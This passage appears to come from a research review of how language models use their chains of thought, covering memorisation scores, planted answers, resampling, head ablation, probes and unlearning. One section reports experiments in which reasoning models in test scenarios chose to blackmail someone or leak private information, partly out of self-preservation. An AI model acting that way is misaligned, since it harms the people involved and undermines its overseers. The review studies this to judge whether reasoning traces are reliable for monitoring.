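Remembered solution patterns are harder to detect because the model can apply them to new numbers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for them in OLMo 2 13B, a model whose training text is public and searchable. At each token in a chain, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates and looked up how often each appeared in similar contexts in the training text. Their score is the rank correlation between the model's probabilities and these frequencies. A value near 1 means that the model gives higher probabilities to candidates that were more common in those contexts.

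They calculated the score for three contexts: the words immediately before the token (local), influential words in the question, and influential words earlier in the model's answer. In one counting problem, the model wrote the wrong number after "appearing". The local score was 0.81 and the question score was 0.03, which suggests that a common phrase influenced the model more than the list it was supposed to count.

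On GSM8K, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of wrong tokens. One score will usually be the highest even if all three are low, so this does not mean that memorisation caused 67% of the errors. The correlation can also reflect correct knowledge. For example, 90 may often follow "6 × 15 =" in the training text because it is the right answer. On ordinary problems, correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones.

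The scores still help locate errors. In faulty steps from the mathematical word problems, the highest-scoring token was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a randomly chosen token. GPT-4o labelled the wrong tokens, so these figures depend on its labels.

Li and colleagues also changed the numbers in GSM8K problems by making them larger, dividing them by 100 or writing them in binary, and accuracy fell from 82.0% to 25.6%. The library in one problem could then have 79 shelves of 178 books, 0.06 shelves of 0.15 books, or 110 shelves of 1111 books in binary. These changes make the problems harder or absurd as well as less familiar, so the fall in accuracy doesn't measure memorisation alone.

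They conclude that chains make a model more dependent on familiar input. On bare formulas, the changes reduced accuracy by 50.5 points with a chain (from 89.8% to 39.3%) and by 22 points without one (from 33.3% to 11.3%). But accuracy started much higher with a chain, and the model kept 44% of it, compared with 34% without a chain. In proportion, the chain made the model slightly less sensitive to the changes.

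This work studies how models write chains, not how they read them. Researchers could apply the same score to the readout by planting 45 in a chain given to OLMo 2. If the model copies from the chain, it should give 45 a high probability even when 45 rarely follows "the answer is" in the training text. Using the method on Qwen, Llama or Gemma would require searchable copies of their training data.

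### Familiar problems with a changed answer

Another way to detect a memorised solution is to alter a well-known problem so that the usual answer is wrong. RoR-Bench contains 158 such problems in Chinese. One problem is to count a square's corners after a change to one of its sides. The correct answer is four, but models often give five, the answer to the familiar puzzle about cutting off a corner.

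A different team (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used these problems in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* to test whether models depend more on a stated answer or on the reasoning around it. They varied the amount of help in the prompt. The table gives averages for the five models they tested in every condition, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Help in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
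| Correct answer, no reasoning | 89.5% |
| Reasoning that includes the answer | 77.0% |
| The same reasoning with the answer masked | 57.9% |
| Reasoning without the sentences that reveal the answer | 46.5% |
| None | 28.6% |

The paper's headline result, a 26.9-point drop when the answer is masked, compares ten models that saw only the answer with five that saw masked reasoning. A more direct comparison, between the same reasoning with and without the answer, shows a drop of 19.1 points. The answer clearly helped, but so did the rest of the text, since the masked reasoning kept about 60% of the benefit of the full version and even the version without the revealing sentences kept 37%.

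Wu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the models' memory is anchored to answers. But the answers were in the prompt, so the models did not have to remember them. The models could also reason further before replying, unlike those in Liu's readout tests.

In a second experiment, the researchers combined right and wrong answers with right and wrong reasoning. The wrong answers and reasoning came from the original version of the problem. Accuracy was 8.1% when both were wrong, 41.4% when only the reasoning was right and 56.6% when only the answer was right. Both affected accuracy, but the answer had a larger effect.

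This design cannot distinguish copying from recall, because the wrong answer in the prompt is also the one a model would recall from the original problem. If the model answers that the square has five corners, it may have copied the five from the prompt or recalled the familiar puzzle. Planting seven instead and counting how often models repeat it would distinguish the two, because seven is not the answer to either version of the problem.

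Replacing story problems with bare arithmetic removes familiar patterns more cleanly. *Reasoning or Memorization?* uses a program to generate arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operators. Qwen2.5's accuracy on them fell steadily as the number of steps increased, as one would expect if the model had to calculate. If readout tests used such expressions, the model would have no stored answer to recall, and the expression itself would specify the operations.

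### Copying before instruction tuning

The models in Garcia's main tests, and most of those in Liu's, were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests. This training may also teach a model to trust an answer it is given. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, DeepSeek-R1 got 93% of the problems right when the prompt supplied the correct answer, but 51% when the prompt also claimed that this answer was wrong. Instructions can therefore change how much a model relies on a stated answer. Garcia leaves open whether instruction tuning caused the behaviour he observed.

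Liu tested this with base models, the versions that exist before instruction tuning, on 200 problems each.

| Base model | Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy, intact chain | Copy contribution (points) | Gave the planted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0 | 75.5% | 73.0 | 71.5% |
| Gemma | 0 | 43.5% | 33.5 | 30.0% |
| Llama | 0 | 6.5% | 4.0 | 5.5% |
| Llama | 4 | 98.5% | 97.5 | 89.0% |

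The clearest evidence comes from Qwen, whose base model gave the planted number in 71.5% of trials even though it had no worked examples to imitate. So instruction tuning can't be the only cause of copying in Qwen models.

Llama's result without examples is uninformative because the model could hardly answer even with an intact chain. Adding four worked examples solved that problem, but if each example ends with its answer and then repeats it after the marker, the examples demonstrate the copying being tested. Liu acknowledges that he can't tell whether the model already tended to copy or learned the pattern from the examples. Examples whose chains stop before the final result would show the model the format without showing it how to copy.

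It is also unclear whether instruction tuning strengthens copying. Liu says it does, and reports that Gemma's copy contribution rose from 77% to 90% of its score with an intact chain. By the same calculation, Qwen's fell from 97% to 92%. The comparison is rough because he tested the tuned models only on problems they had already solved but did not select problems for the base models.

Tuning may even have made Gemma more resistant to planted numbers. The base model gave the planted number in 30% of trials, although it answered only 43.5% correctly with intact chains. The tuned model did so in 12% to 19% of trials on the problems that passed the format check. The samples differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

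Base models could still have learned to copy during pretraining. Worked solutions often state a result and then repeat it as the final answer, as GSM8K's do after the marker ####. Wu and colleagues point out that public code repositories contain benchmark problems with their official solutions. A model trained on enough such text could learn that the number after the marker is usually the one just before it.

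If so, the model would still be copying, but the habit might be limited to text that resembles those solutions. Small models repeated a number far more often after "the answer is" than after "Note:", which fits this idea. A direct test would train two small models on the same problems, one with solutions that repeat the result at the end and one with solutions that give it only after the marker. If only the first model followed planted answers, the format of the training text would be the likely cause.

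## Check whether supplied chains stand in for the model's own

Most of the evidence for copying comes from chains that an experimenter edited and put in the model's turn. That evidence applies to ordinary use only if the model treats its own reasoning the same way.

A transformer computes its internal values from the tokens it receives, so supplying exactly what the model wrote, in the same place, produces the same state as if the model had just written it. A supplied chain can have a different effect only if its text differs from what the model would have written. For example, the worked solutions in GSM8K read differently from a model's own, an edit may contradict the sentences around it, and a delimiter can end the chain where the model would have gone on to check its work.

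### Answers that match the end of the model's own chain

Liu let his three models write chains and answers freely for 500 GSM8K problems and compared each final answer with the last number in the chain.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches last number, all problems | 97.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| Answer matches last number, wrong answers only | 94.5% | 95.7% | 90.5% |
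| Accuracy when the last number is correct | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy when the last number is not correct | 3.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% |

Computing and copying both predict that wrong answers will match the last number in the chain nearly 100% of the time, since a model that makes a mistake in its last step and reports the result also repeats that number. He argues that if the models computed their answers and then wrote them down, the wrong answers would be spread over other numbers in the chain, but that doesn't follow.

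The last two rows add little, because if the answer nearly always equals the last number, accuracy must be near 100% when that number is correct and near zero when it isn't.

The check was worth running because a low match rate would have counted against copying. A finer check could test whether the model copies the final answer or works from the steps by looking for chains that have correct steps but state the wrong answer, such as "60 plus 12 is 72. The answer is 74." The model would answer 74 if it were copying and 72 if it were working from the steps. Such slips may be rare, but one person could read the chains for the 164 or so problems, out of 500, that Qwen got wrong in a day.

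### Editing chains that the model wrote

To test whether the source of the chain matters, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write chains for 300 GSM8K problems, then ran the same test on them with a wrong answer stated at the end. The model followed the wrong answer in 69% of trials, compared with 63% for the prewritten chains (p = 0.24). The 95% interval for the 69% rate, from 61% to 76%, is about as wide as 150 problems would give, so the 69% may cover only the chains that had led to the right answer.

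He concludes that the effect does not depend on where the chain came from. The result does make a large drop unlikely, but the edited sentence still doesn't fit the chain. A model that has written "With 12 back, there are 72" would be unlikely to write "The answer is 45" next. The test therefore controls for the style of the steps but not for the contradiction.

Liu shuffled the steps of chains that Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B had written. Llama kept 82.1% of the chain's benefit and Qwen kept 67.1%, almost the same as in the main test (83% and 68%). In these two models, then, the source of the chain makes little difference to how much shuffling reduces its benefit, although many of Qwen's errors were numbered lists instead of answers.

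Llama also retained 77.0% when he shuffled the words and 14.6% when he shuffled the tokens. The 77.0% is hard to reconcile with the copying claim. If he shuffled the words of the whole chain, as in his main test, the correct answer would seldom have come last, yet the model usually gave it. It may have output the number that appeared most often or the one that fit the question.

Liu leaves it to future work to plant numbers and change positions while the model generates freely, so his evidence that the last position has a special status comes only from supplied text.

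### Stopping the model while it writes

Garcia's stopping test, in which the model is prompted for the answer after each step of its own chain, gave similar results in Qwen 2.5-3B and Qwen 2.5-7B.

| Steps written before the stop | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 1.5% | 2% | 14% | 27% | 24% | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.5% | 2% | 8% | 14% | 16% | 49% |

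After one step, each model could answer only about 4% of the problems it eventually solved. Garcia takes this as evidence that the models work towards the answer as they write. For most of these problems, it at least rules out the possibility that the model had an answer ready at the start and wrote a chain it didn't need.

The scores for whole chains look low, though. In Liu's tests, Qwen2.5-7B solved 89.4% of its GSM8K problems with its own chains. Harder problems and the stray minus signs that affected this model in Garcia's other experiments could each explain part of the gap. If scoring errors lowered every column, the models may have had some answers earlier than the table suggests.

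The averages also don't show what happens in a single chain. In a similar test on patient data in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), the average probability of the answer rose steadily along the chain, but in most individual chains it jumped at one point. In the library problem, the jump might come when the model writes 72. The late rise in accuracy would then show when the number became available to copy.

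A stopping test also can't show when the outcome became settled. A model that has to answer immediately after "Six shelves of 15 hold 90 books" may well say 90. If allowed to continue, the same model might reach 72 every time. In that case, 72 was already almost certain when the model was stopped, even though the model couldn't yet give it as an answer.

### Letting the model write a different sentence

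To find out when the outcome becomes settled, the experimenter has to let the model continue the chain. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one right and one wrong chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences, and the model regenerated the rest of the chain 100 times from each sentence onwards.

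This method, called resampling, compares two sets of continuations. In one, the original sentence stays and the model writes what follows. In the other, the model also writes a new sentence in its place. The researchers kept only new sentences whose meaning differed enough from the original, according to a model that measures similarity of meaning, and calculated

importance = D_KL[p(answer | new sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence)].

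D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model reaches 72 in 90% of continuations after "Now add the 12 returned books" and in 50% after other sentences. If all other answers count as one, the importance of the sentence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

Bogdan and colleagues also forced an immediate answer after each sentence of the same chains. Calculations changed the answer most in this test, whereas the most important sentences under resampling were those that set a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked.

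In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was on course to answer 20 until its thirteenth sentence began a conversion to decimal, which led it to the correct answer, 19. Accuracy under resampling rose sharply at that sentence. Forcing an answer at that point did not reveal the rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion. Later calculations can have little effect under resampling, because a model that has settled on a plan will usually carry it out whichever sentence comes next.

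The choice of problems affects these scores. If a model solves the library problem every time, every sentence gets an importance score near zero, even if the model needed a chain to solve it. The ranking of sentence types is also provisional because the main analysis covers ten problems and one model.

Resampling also does not test whether the readout merely copies the answer statement. The thirteenth sentence changed everything the model wrote afterwards, including that statement, so a readout that only copied it would have produced the same rise in accuracy. Planning sentences can therefore drive the answer during generation even if the readout does not use them, which is consistent with both Garcia's and Liu's results.

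The method takes a lot of compute. Resampling every sentence of the 20 chains 100 times would take about 288,000 continuations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* proposes using small classifiers to predict a sentence's importance from the model's internal activations. This takes less compute, but training the classifiers still requires importance scores from resampling.

### Sentences written by hand and sentences the model would write

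Resampling also provides a control for edits, because the experimenter can resample until the model itself produces a sentence with the intended meaning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared such sentences with three kinds of inserted text. The experiments used large open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1-0528, in scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or expose private information. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, ethical concerns and other thoughts that might deter the model. The table shows how often a sentence had no visible effect on the text around it.

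| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Whistleblowing: no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Another model's chain | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| The same model's chain from another run | 27.6% | 17.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% |

The final decisions differed more. Inserted sentences of the first three kinds mostly had effects near zero, while resampled ones eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing in some cases. Yet handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate plan in 64.7% of the blackmail cases, nearly as often as resampled ones (67.4%). Much of the difference in final decisions must therefore have arisen after that point, perhaps because the models returned to their earlier plan.

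Sentences from the same model did no better than handwritten ones. Whether the words fit what the model has just written seems to matter more than whether they are its own. This makes Garcia's test with self-written chains less reassuring, because the planted answer did not fit the steps the model had written.

Macar and colleagues matched the sentences by general meaning, so another possible explanation is that the resampled doubts were more specific to the situation than the handwritten ones, and therefore more persuasive. The scenarios also call for a decision, and a doubt about blackmail may affect a model's answer quite differently from a number in an arithmetic problem.

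Macar and colleagues found a related problem with deletion. If someone removes "Now add the 12 returned books", the model may write the same thing two sentences later, and the deletion will seem to have no effect. They therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, counted the attempts, and measured a sentence's importance only in continuations with nothing similar. Before this correction, all types of sentence looked about equally important in the blackmail scenario. Afterwards, planning sentences looked clearly more important than the rest, and statements about self-preservation had almost no effect.

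The correction can introduce another confound, because continuations that never return to an idea may be unusual in other ways. For example, a chain that never mentions the 12 returned books may come from a run in which the model misread the question. An experimenter would then attribute the resulting error to the missing sentence instead of the misreading.

### What models do with an inserted error

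A supplied chain that ends with a delimiter gives the model little chance to repair an error. To allow for repair, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains that had led to the right answer, changed one step, cut the chain after that step and let the model continue. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, from 21,238 continuations. A bypass means that the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

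| Questions | Accuracy before the edit | Followed the error | Bypassed it | Corrected it openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 94.5% | 1.6% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 41.5% | 36.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% |

The model followed errors more often on tasks that were harder for it. The kind of edit doesn't explain this. The GSM8K edits changed numbers and the others changed claims, but when Jia and Mu changed numbers in multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, the model still followed the error in 64.5% of cases.

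If the model samples its continuations, some of the wrong answers on hard questions would have occurred without any edit. Researchers could estimate how many by cutting the same chains at the same points without adding an error. But Jia and Mu show that continuations with wrong answers reused words from the inserted error more often than bypasses did, so the edit probably caused much of the difference.

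Their conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks goes too far. They argue that making the model continue from the error stops it from working the problem out again, but the question is still in the prompt. After "Six shelves of 15 hold 80 books", the model can multiply 6 by 15 again, write "After readers borrow 30, 60 remain" and finish correctly without mentioning the 80. They count this as bypassing the chain, even though the model may have used the rest of the chain to reach its answer.

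The distinction between bypasses and corrections is also unreliable. A language model judge classified the continuations, and the share of bypasses among those that did not follow the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error, but they counted many of the judge's corrections as bypasses. The first column of results is therefore much more reliable than the other two.

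Another model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, followed inserted errors less often overall. In Garcia's test, the same model gave the planted wrong answer 98% of the time. But Garcia changed the answer statement of a finished chain, while Jia and Mu changed a step in an unfinished one. Still, a model can evidently avoid an error inserted halfway through its reasoning and repeat one inserted at the end. An experiment could test how much the chance to continue contributes to this difference by inserting the same wrong number at each point in separate runs and letting the model write freely afterward.

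### Steps that compute and steps that justify

In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) at Brown University looked more closely at single steps. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, pairs of three-digit numbers to add. They put 256 of its chains into a standard form, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546", followed by two statements of the sum. They then changed a number that one step depends on and looked at the model's next output. If the chain now reads "611 + 30 =", a model that uses the changed number should write 641, and one that ignores it should write 541.

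Across the steps, the model's output fitted the edit 39.3% of the time. The result is most surprising where the model only had to repeat the sum from the previous step. It copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original sum. Kang and colleagues infer that when the model gave the original sum, it had reached its answer independently of the chain.

The model could also have added the two numbers again, because "541 + 5" still appeared before the altered sum. In that case, it would have used the chain, but not the part the researchers changed. The question also gives both numbers, and a model of this size may be able to add them in one pass without using the chain. Removing the earlier steps as well would distinguish between these explanations.

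In a second experiment, they let the model continue writing after the edit. They read 60 of the 3,072 continuations themselves and had a language model classify all of them.

| What the model did | Classed as | Human readers | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | Reasoning | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | Reasoning | 3.3% | 11.7% |
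| Added a step that made the error harmless | Justification | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gave the right answer despite wrong steps | Justification | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one case in the third row, after an edit to the sum 252 + 175, the model wrote "252 + 500 − 325", which also equals 427. That is an odd way to add the numbers, so the model seems to have arranged the step to reach a result it already had.

Kang and colleagues conclude from both experiments that some steps compute the answer and others justify it. The odd cases are good evidence that justification happens. How often the model computes is less certain, because an open correction could come either from checking the sum or from a conflict with an answer the model already had. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a model's behaviour after an edit may not show what it would have done without one.

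### Whether the edit changes how the model works

Kang and colleagues tested that last point by controlling attention, which determines how much each earlier token in a transformer contributes to the current one. They edited the second addition step and recorded how often the model's next output was consistent with the edit.

| Attention pattern | Output fits the edit |
|---|---|
| The model's own response to the edited chain | 21.1% |
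| Taken from other edited chains | 14.7% |
| Taken from unedited chains | 73.3% |

The model seems to shift its attention away from a number that doesn't fit. When the researchers prevented the shift, the model used the number in most cases. Holding the attention pattern fixed can't alone explain the rise to 73.3%, because patterns from other edited chains produced no rise.

An ordinary edit may therefore make a step look less important than it was in the unedited chain. On this step, the model appears to depend on the number about a fifth of the time when judged by the text edit alone, and nearly three quarters of the time when judged by the attention test. Kang and colleagues chose this step for close study, and most of the others showed the pattern less strongly, so a gap this large is not typical.

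The bias can affect the copying claim in both directions. If small models also give less weight to numbers that don't fit, edits to the steps will understate how much the readout uses those steps. But a planted answer that contradicts the steps doesn't fit either, so its followed-wrong rate may understate how readily a model repeats an answer that looks plausible. Liu's results hint at this, since his two main models repeated a wrong number more often when it was off by one than when it was random.

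### Larger models and hidden chains

Jia and Mu's study, from September 2026, tested models with up to 9 billion parameters, but size alone doesn't prevent tests on larger ones. Macar and colleagues resampled chains from models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and Kang and colleagues repeated their first two experiments on DeepSeek-R1. Both groups could do this because the models' weights are public, which lets a researcher see the whole chain and restart the model at any token.

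Closed models are harder to test. Garcia did not try his planted answers on models such as GPT-4o or Gemini because, he writes, their standard system prompts often prevent an experimenter from inserting a conflicting chain. A hidden chain is a more basic obstacle. If a provider returns only the answer, or a summary of the reasoning, an experimenter can't edit a step, stop the model after it, resample from it, or even compare the answer with the last number in the chain. The experimenter could paste a worked solution with a wrong last line into a user message, but that would test how the model reads someone else's work, and the model could then solve the problem again in a hidden chain.

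## Control experiments that intervene inside the network

With open weights, researchers can also change a model's internal values while it reads a chain. If a small model copies 72 from the end of the library chain, some part of the network must carry the number from there to where the answer begins. Researchers can look for that part and disable it.

Attention heads are the most likely carriers of information from the chain of thought to the answer. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, and each head copies information from selected earlier tokens into the internal state at the current token. Ablation disables a head, often by setting its output to zero. Activation patching, which Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used to measure a chain's influence, replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from another run.

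Damage to almost any component can lower accuracy, so a drop in accuracy after ablating an attention head doesn't show that the head carried the answer. Experimenters therefore also disable randomly chosen heads for comparison. If they ablate a head by setting its output to zero, later layers may fail simply because the output is rarely zero in normal use and they now receive an input unlike any in training. To control for this, experimenters replace the head's output with its average over many texts.

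### Disabling the heads that attend to the answer

Liu ranked the attention heads in his three small models by how strongly they attended to the correct answer from the end of the supplied chain. He then set the top five to zero on a separate set of problems, 100 each for Qwen and Llama and 165 for Gemma.

| Model | No heads disabled | Top five disabled | Five random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
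| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.0% | 79.0% | 99.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The Llama result is the clearest. Intervening on five heads lowered the score by 20 points, while intervening on random sets of heads caused no loss on average, and a permutation test with 1,000 draws gave p < 0.001. General damage to the network can't explain that difference. The random control is much weaker for the other two models, because Liu used only one random set for each.

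He also read Llama's 21 wrong answers after the ablation. None was a verbatim copy, and 14 were two or three times the correct answer. He interprets this as a shift from copying to recalculating. But a model that answers 144 instead of 72 may still be reading the 72 and then doubling it, so these errors don't show that the ablation blocked the copying route.

Disabling five heads did not reduce Qwen's accuracy, so Liu disabled more, in order of rank, on 200 problems. Accuracy was still 85.5% with 14 heads disabled, but fell to 67.5% with 15 and 22.0% with 20. He concludes that copying in Qwen is spread over many heads. General damage is a more serious alternative explanation here, because he reports no comparison with random sets of 15 or 20 heads. In a related test with shuffled chains, disabling random heads from the same layers did about as much harm as disabling the selected ones (p =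 0.38), and he acknowledges that shuffled chains are fragile under any ablation.

The first five heads may also matter more in Qwen than their zero loss suggests. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which other heads took over when researchers disabled the usual ones.

### Zero or average

Liu repeated the ablations, replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero. This removes the head's information about the particular problem but keeps the part of its output that is the same for every problem, which later layers may depend on.

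The measured effect of removing a head can depend heavily on whether its output is set to zero or replaced with its average over many problems. Zeroing one head in Gemma's fifteenth layer caused a 19.4-point drop, the largest for any single head, while replacing its output with the average caused a drop of 0.5 points. If the head mainly carried the answer, the replacement should also have caused a large drop, because the average does not contain the answer to a particular problem, such as 72. Most of the 19.4-point drop therefore probably came from losing a signal that is constant across problems. The head was also not among the five that attended most to the answer.

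In Llama, the largest loss from replacing heads with the average was 6.5 points, about a third of the loss from zeroing the top five. In Qwen, replacing 20 heads with the average led to a loss of 33.5 points, compared with 77.5 when they were zeroed. Gemma lost 52 points with 20 heads replaced, so its copying, or something else it needs for these problems, depends on heads in the selected group. Liu says the two methods agree in aggregate. Both show that the selected heads matter, but they give different estimates of how much, and his description of Llama as the model with the most localised copying is based largely on the zeroing results.

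### Restoring what shuffling removed

Patching allows a test in the other direction, because the experimenter can try to repair a failure instead of causing one. Liu ran Qwen on each problem twice, once with the steps in order and once shuffled, and pasted the outputs of selected heads from the ordered run into the shuffled one. He chose 20 heads on 34 problems and tested them on 150 others. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 88.0%, which closes 61% of the gap to 100%:

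(88.0 − 69.3)/(100 − 69.3) = 0.61.

Liu considers this immune to the objection about unnatural states, because every pasted value comes from a real run. But the patch mixes values from two runs into a combination that occurred in neither, and Kang and colleagues cite evidence that a patch can activate a pathway that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Liu also doesn't report a comparison with random heads. He argues from the uneven spread of effects across the 336 heads that a random 20 would recover much less.

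The choice of heads was only moderately stable. When he split the data in half and selected 20 heads from each half, the two sets shared about 13 heads on average. Six of the 20 heads chosen by patching were also among the 20 that paid most attention to the answer, compared with about one expected by chance. The best single head raised accuracy to 81.3% on its own. It is in the first layer, where heads have access only to the raw tokens and their positions, so it may help the model register the order of the text rather than deliver the answer.

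### Why this is not a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together account for a behaviour. To establish one, a researcher would have to show both that the set is enough to produce the behaviour and that disabling it impairs the behaviour. Liu examined only attention heads, not the MLPs that make up the other half of each layer, and he did not test whether his heads are enough. He describes his results as sensitivity profiles and treats the text edits as the main evidence for copying.

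He compared the selected heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. The top 20 heads of each kind had seven in common in Gemma and five in Llama, both well above chance, but only two in Qwen. So heads known to copy text are probably involved in Gemma and Llama.

None of this shows whether the model chooses the answer by position or by meaning. A head that retrieves 72 because it comes last and one that retrieves it because it fits the question would both attend to 72, and disabling either would lower accuracy. In Liu's test, after the words of a chain were shuffled, the attention of 95.8% of Qwen's heads followed the words more than the positions. This is some evidence against a purely positional account, although most of those heads may have nothing to do with the answer.

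A more direct test would plant 45 at the end of the chain and then disable the selected heads. If those heads copy whatever number comes last, the followed-wrong rate should fall. Disabling the same heads on chains cut before the answer would show whether the model can still finish a calculation without them. If the rate fell and the model could still finish the calculation, that would be good evidence of a separate copying route.

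### Where short phrases have their effect

Wang and Wei used patching to study why a chain shuffled in three-word blocks helps more than one shuffled word by word. In one of their configurations, they ran the model on both versions of each MMLU-Pro chain. They copied the internal states from the block-shuffled run into the word-shuffled run, one layer at a time, at every position in the chain. They measured how much each patch closed the gap between the two runs in the model's preference for the correct answer.

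Patching anywhere from layer 4 to layer 12 recovered most of the difference, and patching later layers recovered much less. They conclude that the benefit of short phrases forms in the early and middle layers. The drop in later layers suggests that the model has by then already passed on the information it uses from the chain. The high recovery in early layers may be less informative. If they matched the states by position, patching every position in an early layer is close to swapping in the other text, so recovery should be high whatever the mechanism.

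They also patched only the first, second or third word of each block. The later words recovered substantially more than the first, as expected if a word becomes more useful once the model has read it with the words just before it. Patching in states from a different question's chain would be a useful control because it would show how much of the recovery depends on the content of the phrases and how much on their being less jumbled.

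In a third check, they calculated which tokens in the chain most affected the probability of the correct answer. These tokens came in runs averaging 2.22 tokens. This average is hard to interpret without a baseline, because tokens picked at random also fall mostly into short runs. If the method marked half of all tokens at random, the average run would be two tokens long.

### When the answer forms

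Other researchers have used models' internal states to test whether they already have an answer before they write the chain. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models small systems of equations such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The models restated the equations, wrote B = 5, substituted it into the first equation and finished with A = 6.

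At each token and layer, a linear probe (a simple classifier) predicted a variable's value from the model's internal state. Each probe was trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 2,000 new ones. No sum such as 2 + 3 appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising sums. The table gives the best accuracy of any probe for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Value | Before the chain | During the chain |
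|---|---|---|
| B in the example (one calculation) | 50.5% | 100% |
| A in the example (two calculations) | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A in a longer problem (three calculations) | 18.1% | 100% |
| A variable that the answer does not need | 43.7% | 23.7% |

The last row is a control. If the probes could calculate any value from the equations in the text, they should also have done well on the unneeded variable. In the example problem, probe accuracy for the value of B passed 90% one token before the model wrote that value. The same general pattern held in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

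So the models hadn't finished the problem before they began to write, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read. But the 50.5% for B is well above the 10% expected from guessing among digits, and the figure reached 67.4% in Qwen2.5-32B. Some of the simpler work seems to begin while the model reads the question.

A probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it, so Kudo and colleagues also patched the model's internal states. They replaced them with states from a run on a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the written text fixed. A patch succeeded if the model then gave the other problem's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, patches to the chain often succeeded, while patches to the question had little effect. All the successful patches were in the equation the model was completing or in the most recent earlier equation that contained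 the numbers it needed.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chains faithfully reflect the calculation. Their evidence is good for chains of this kind, which end at "A = 1 + 5, A =" and leave the model one sum to do. The model can't copy the answer, 6, because it doesn't appear in the chain. The result agrees with Liu's finding that small models can often complete a calculation when a chain stops short of the answer. It doesn't show what Qwen2.5-7B would do if the chain went on to give a wrong answer.

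The weak effect of patching the question is harder to interpret, because the chain repeats every equation the answer needs. After a patch to "B = 2 + 3" in the question, the model can still use the copy in the chain. Patching both copies at once would show whether the question's version serves as a backup. The researchers also acknowledge that an internal state mixes several kinds of information, so a patch may change more than the intended value.

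### Removing a reasoning step from the model's memory

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, changed the model's parameters instead of its activations. They argue that deleting a sentence from a chain leaves the knowledge it expressed in the parameters, where the model can still use it.

Suppose a model answers that a metal spoon in hot soup will heat up, and its chain includes "Metals conduct heat well". The method trains the model briefly to make that sentence less likely, then asks the question again with no chain. If the answer changes, the researchers count the sentence as faithful, meaning that it expresses something the model relied on. They repeat this for each sentence, starting from the original model every time, and use two scores:

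- The hard score for a chain is 1 if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- The soft score for a sentence is p(answer | original model) − p(answer | model after unlearning).

The model sees no chain when it answers, so the measure concerns the direct route from question to answer. It can't show whether a readout copies from the chain.

The unlearning experiments used four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, with three checks on each unlearning run. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability of the targeted sentence fell by an average of 43.2%. On 20 other questions from the set, the model gave the same answer as before 98.3% of the time, and its score on the general MMLU test fell from 63.9% to 63.8%.

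The first check is easier to pass than it looks, because the researchers describe the sentence probability as adjusted for length, but the adjustment cancels out in the printed formula. The probability of a 20-token sentence therefore falls by 43% if the probability of each token drops by only about 3%.

The second check matters more, because the hard score gives each chain several chances to pass. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, unlearning one sentence changed 4.3% of Llama-3-8B's answers to other questions. With about five sentences per chain, and treating the changes as independent, side effects of that size would change the answer at least once in

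1 − 0.957⁵ ≈ 20%

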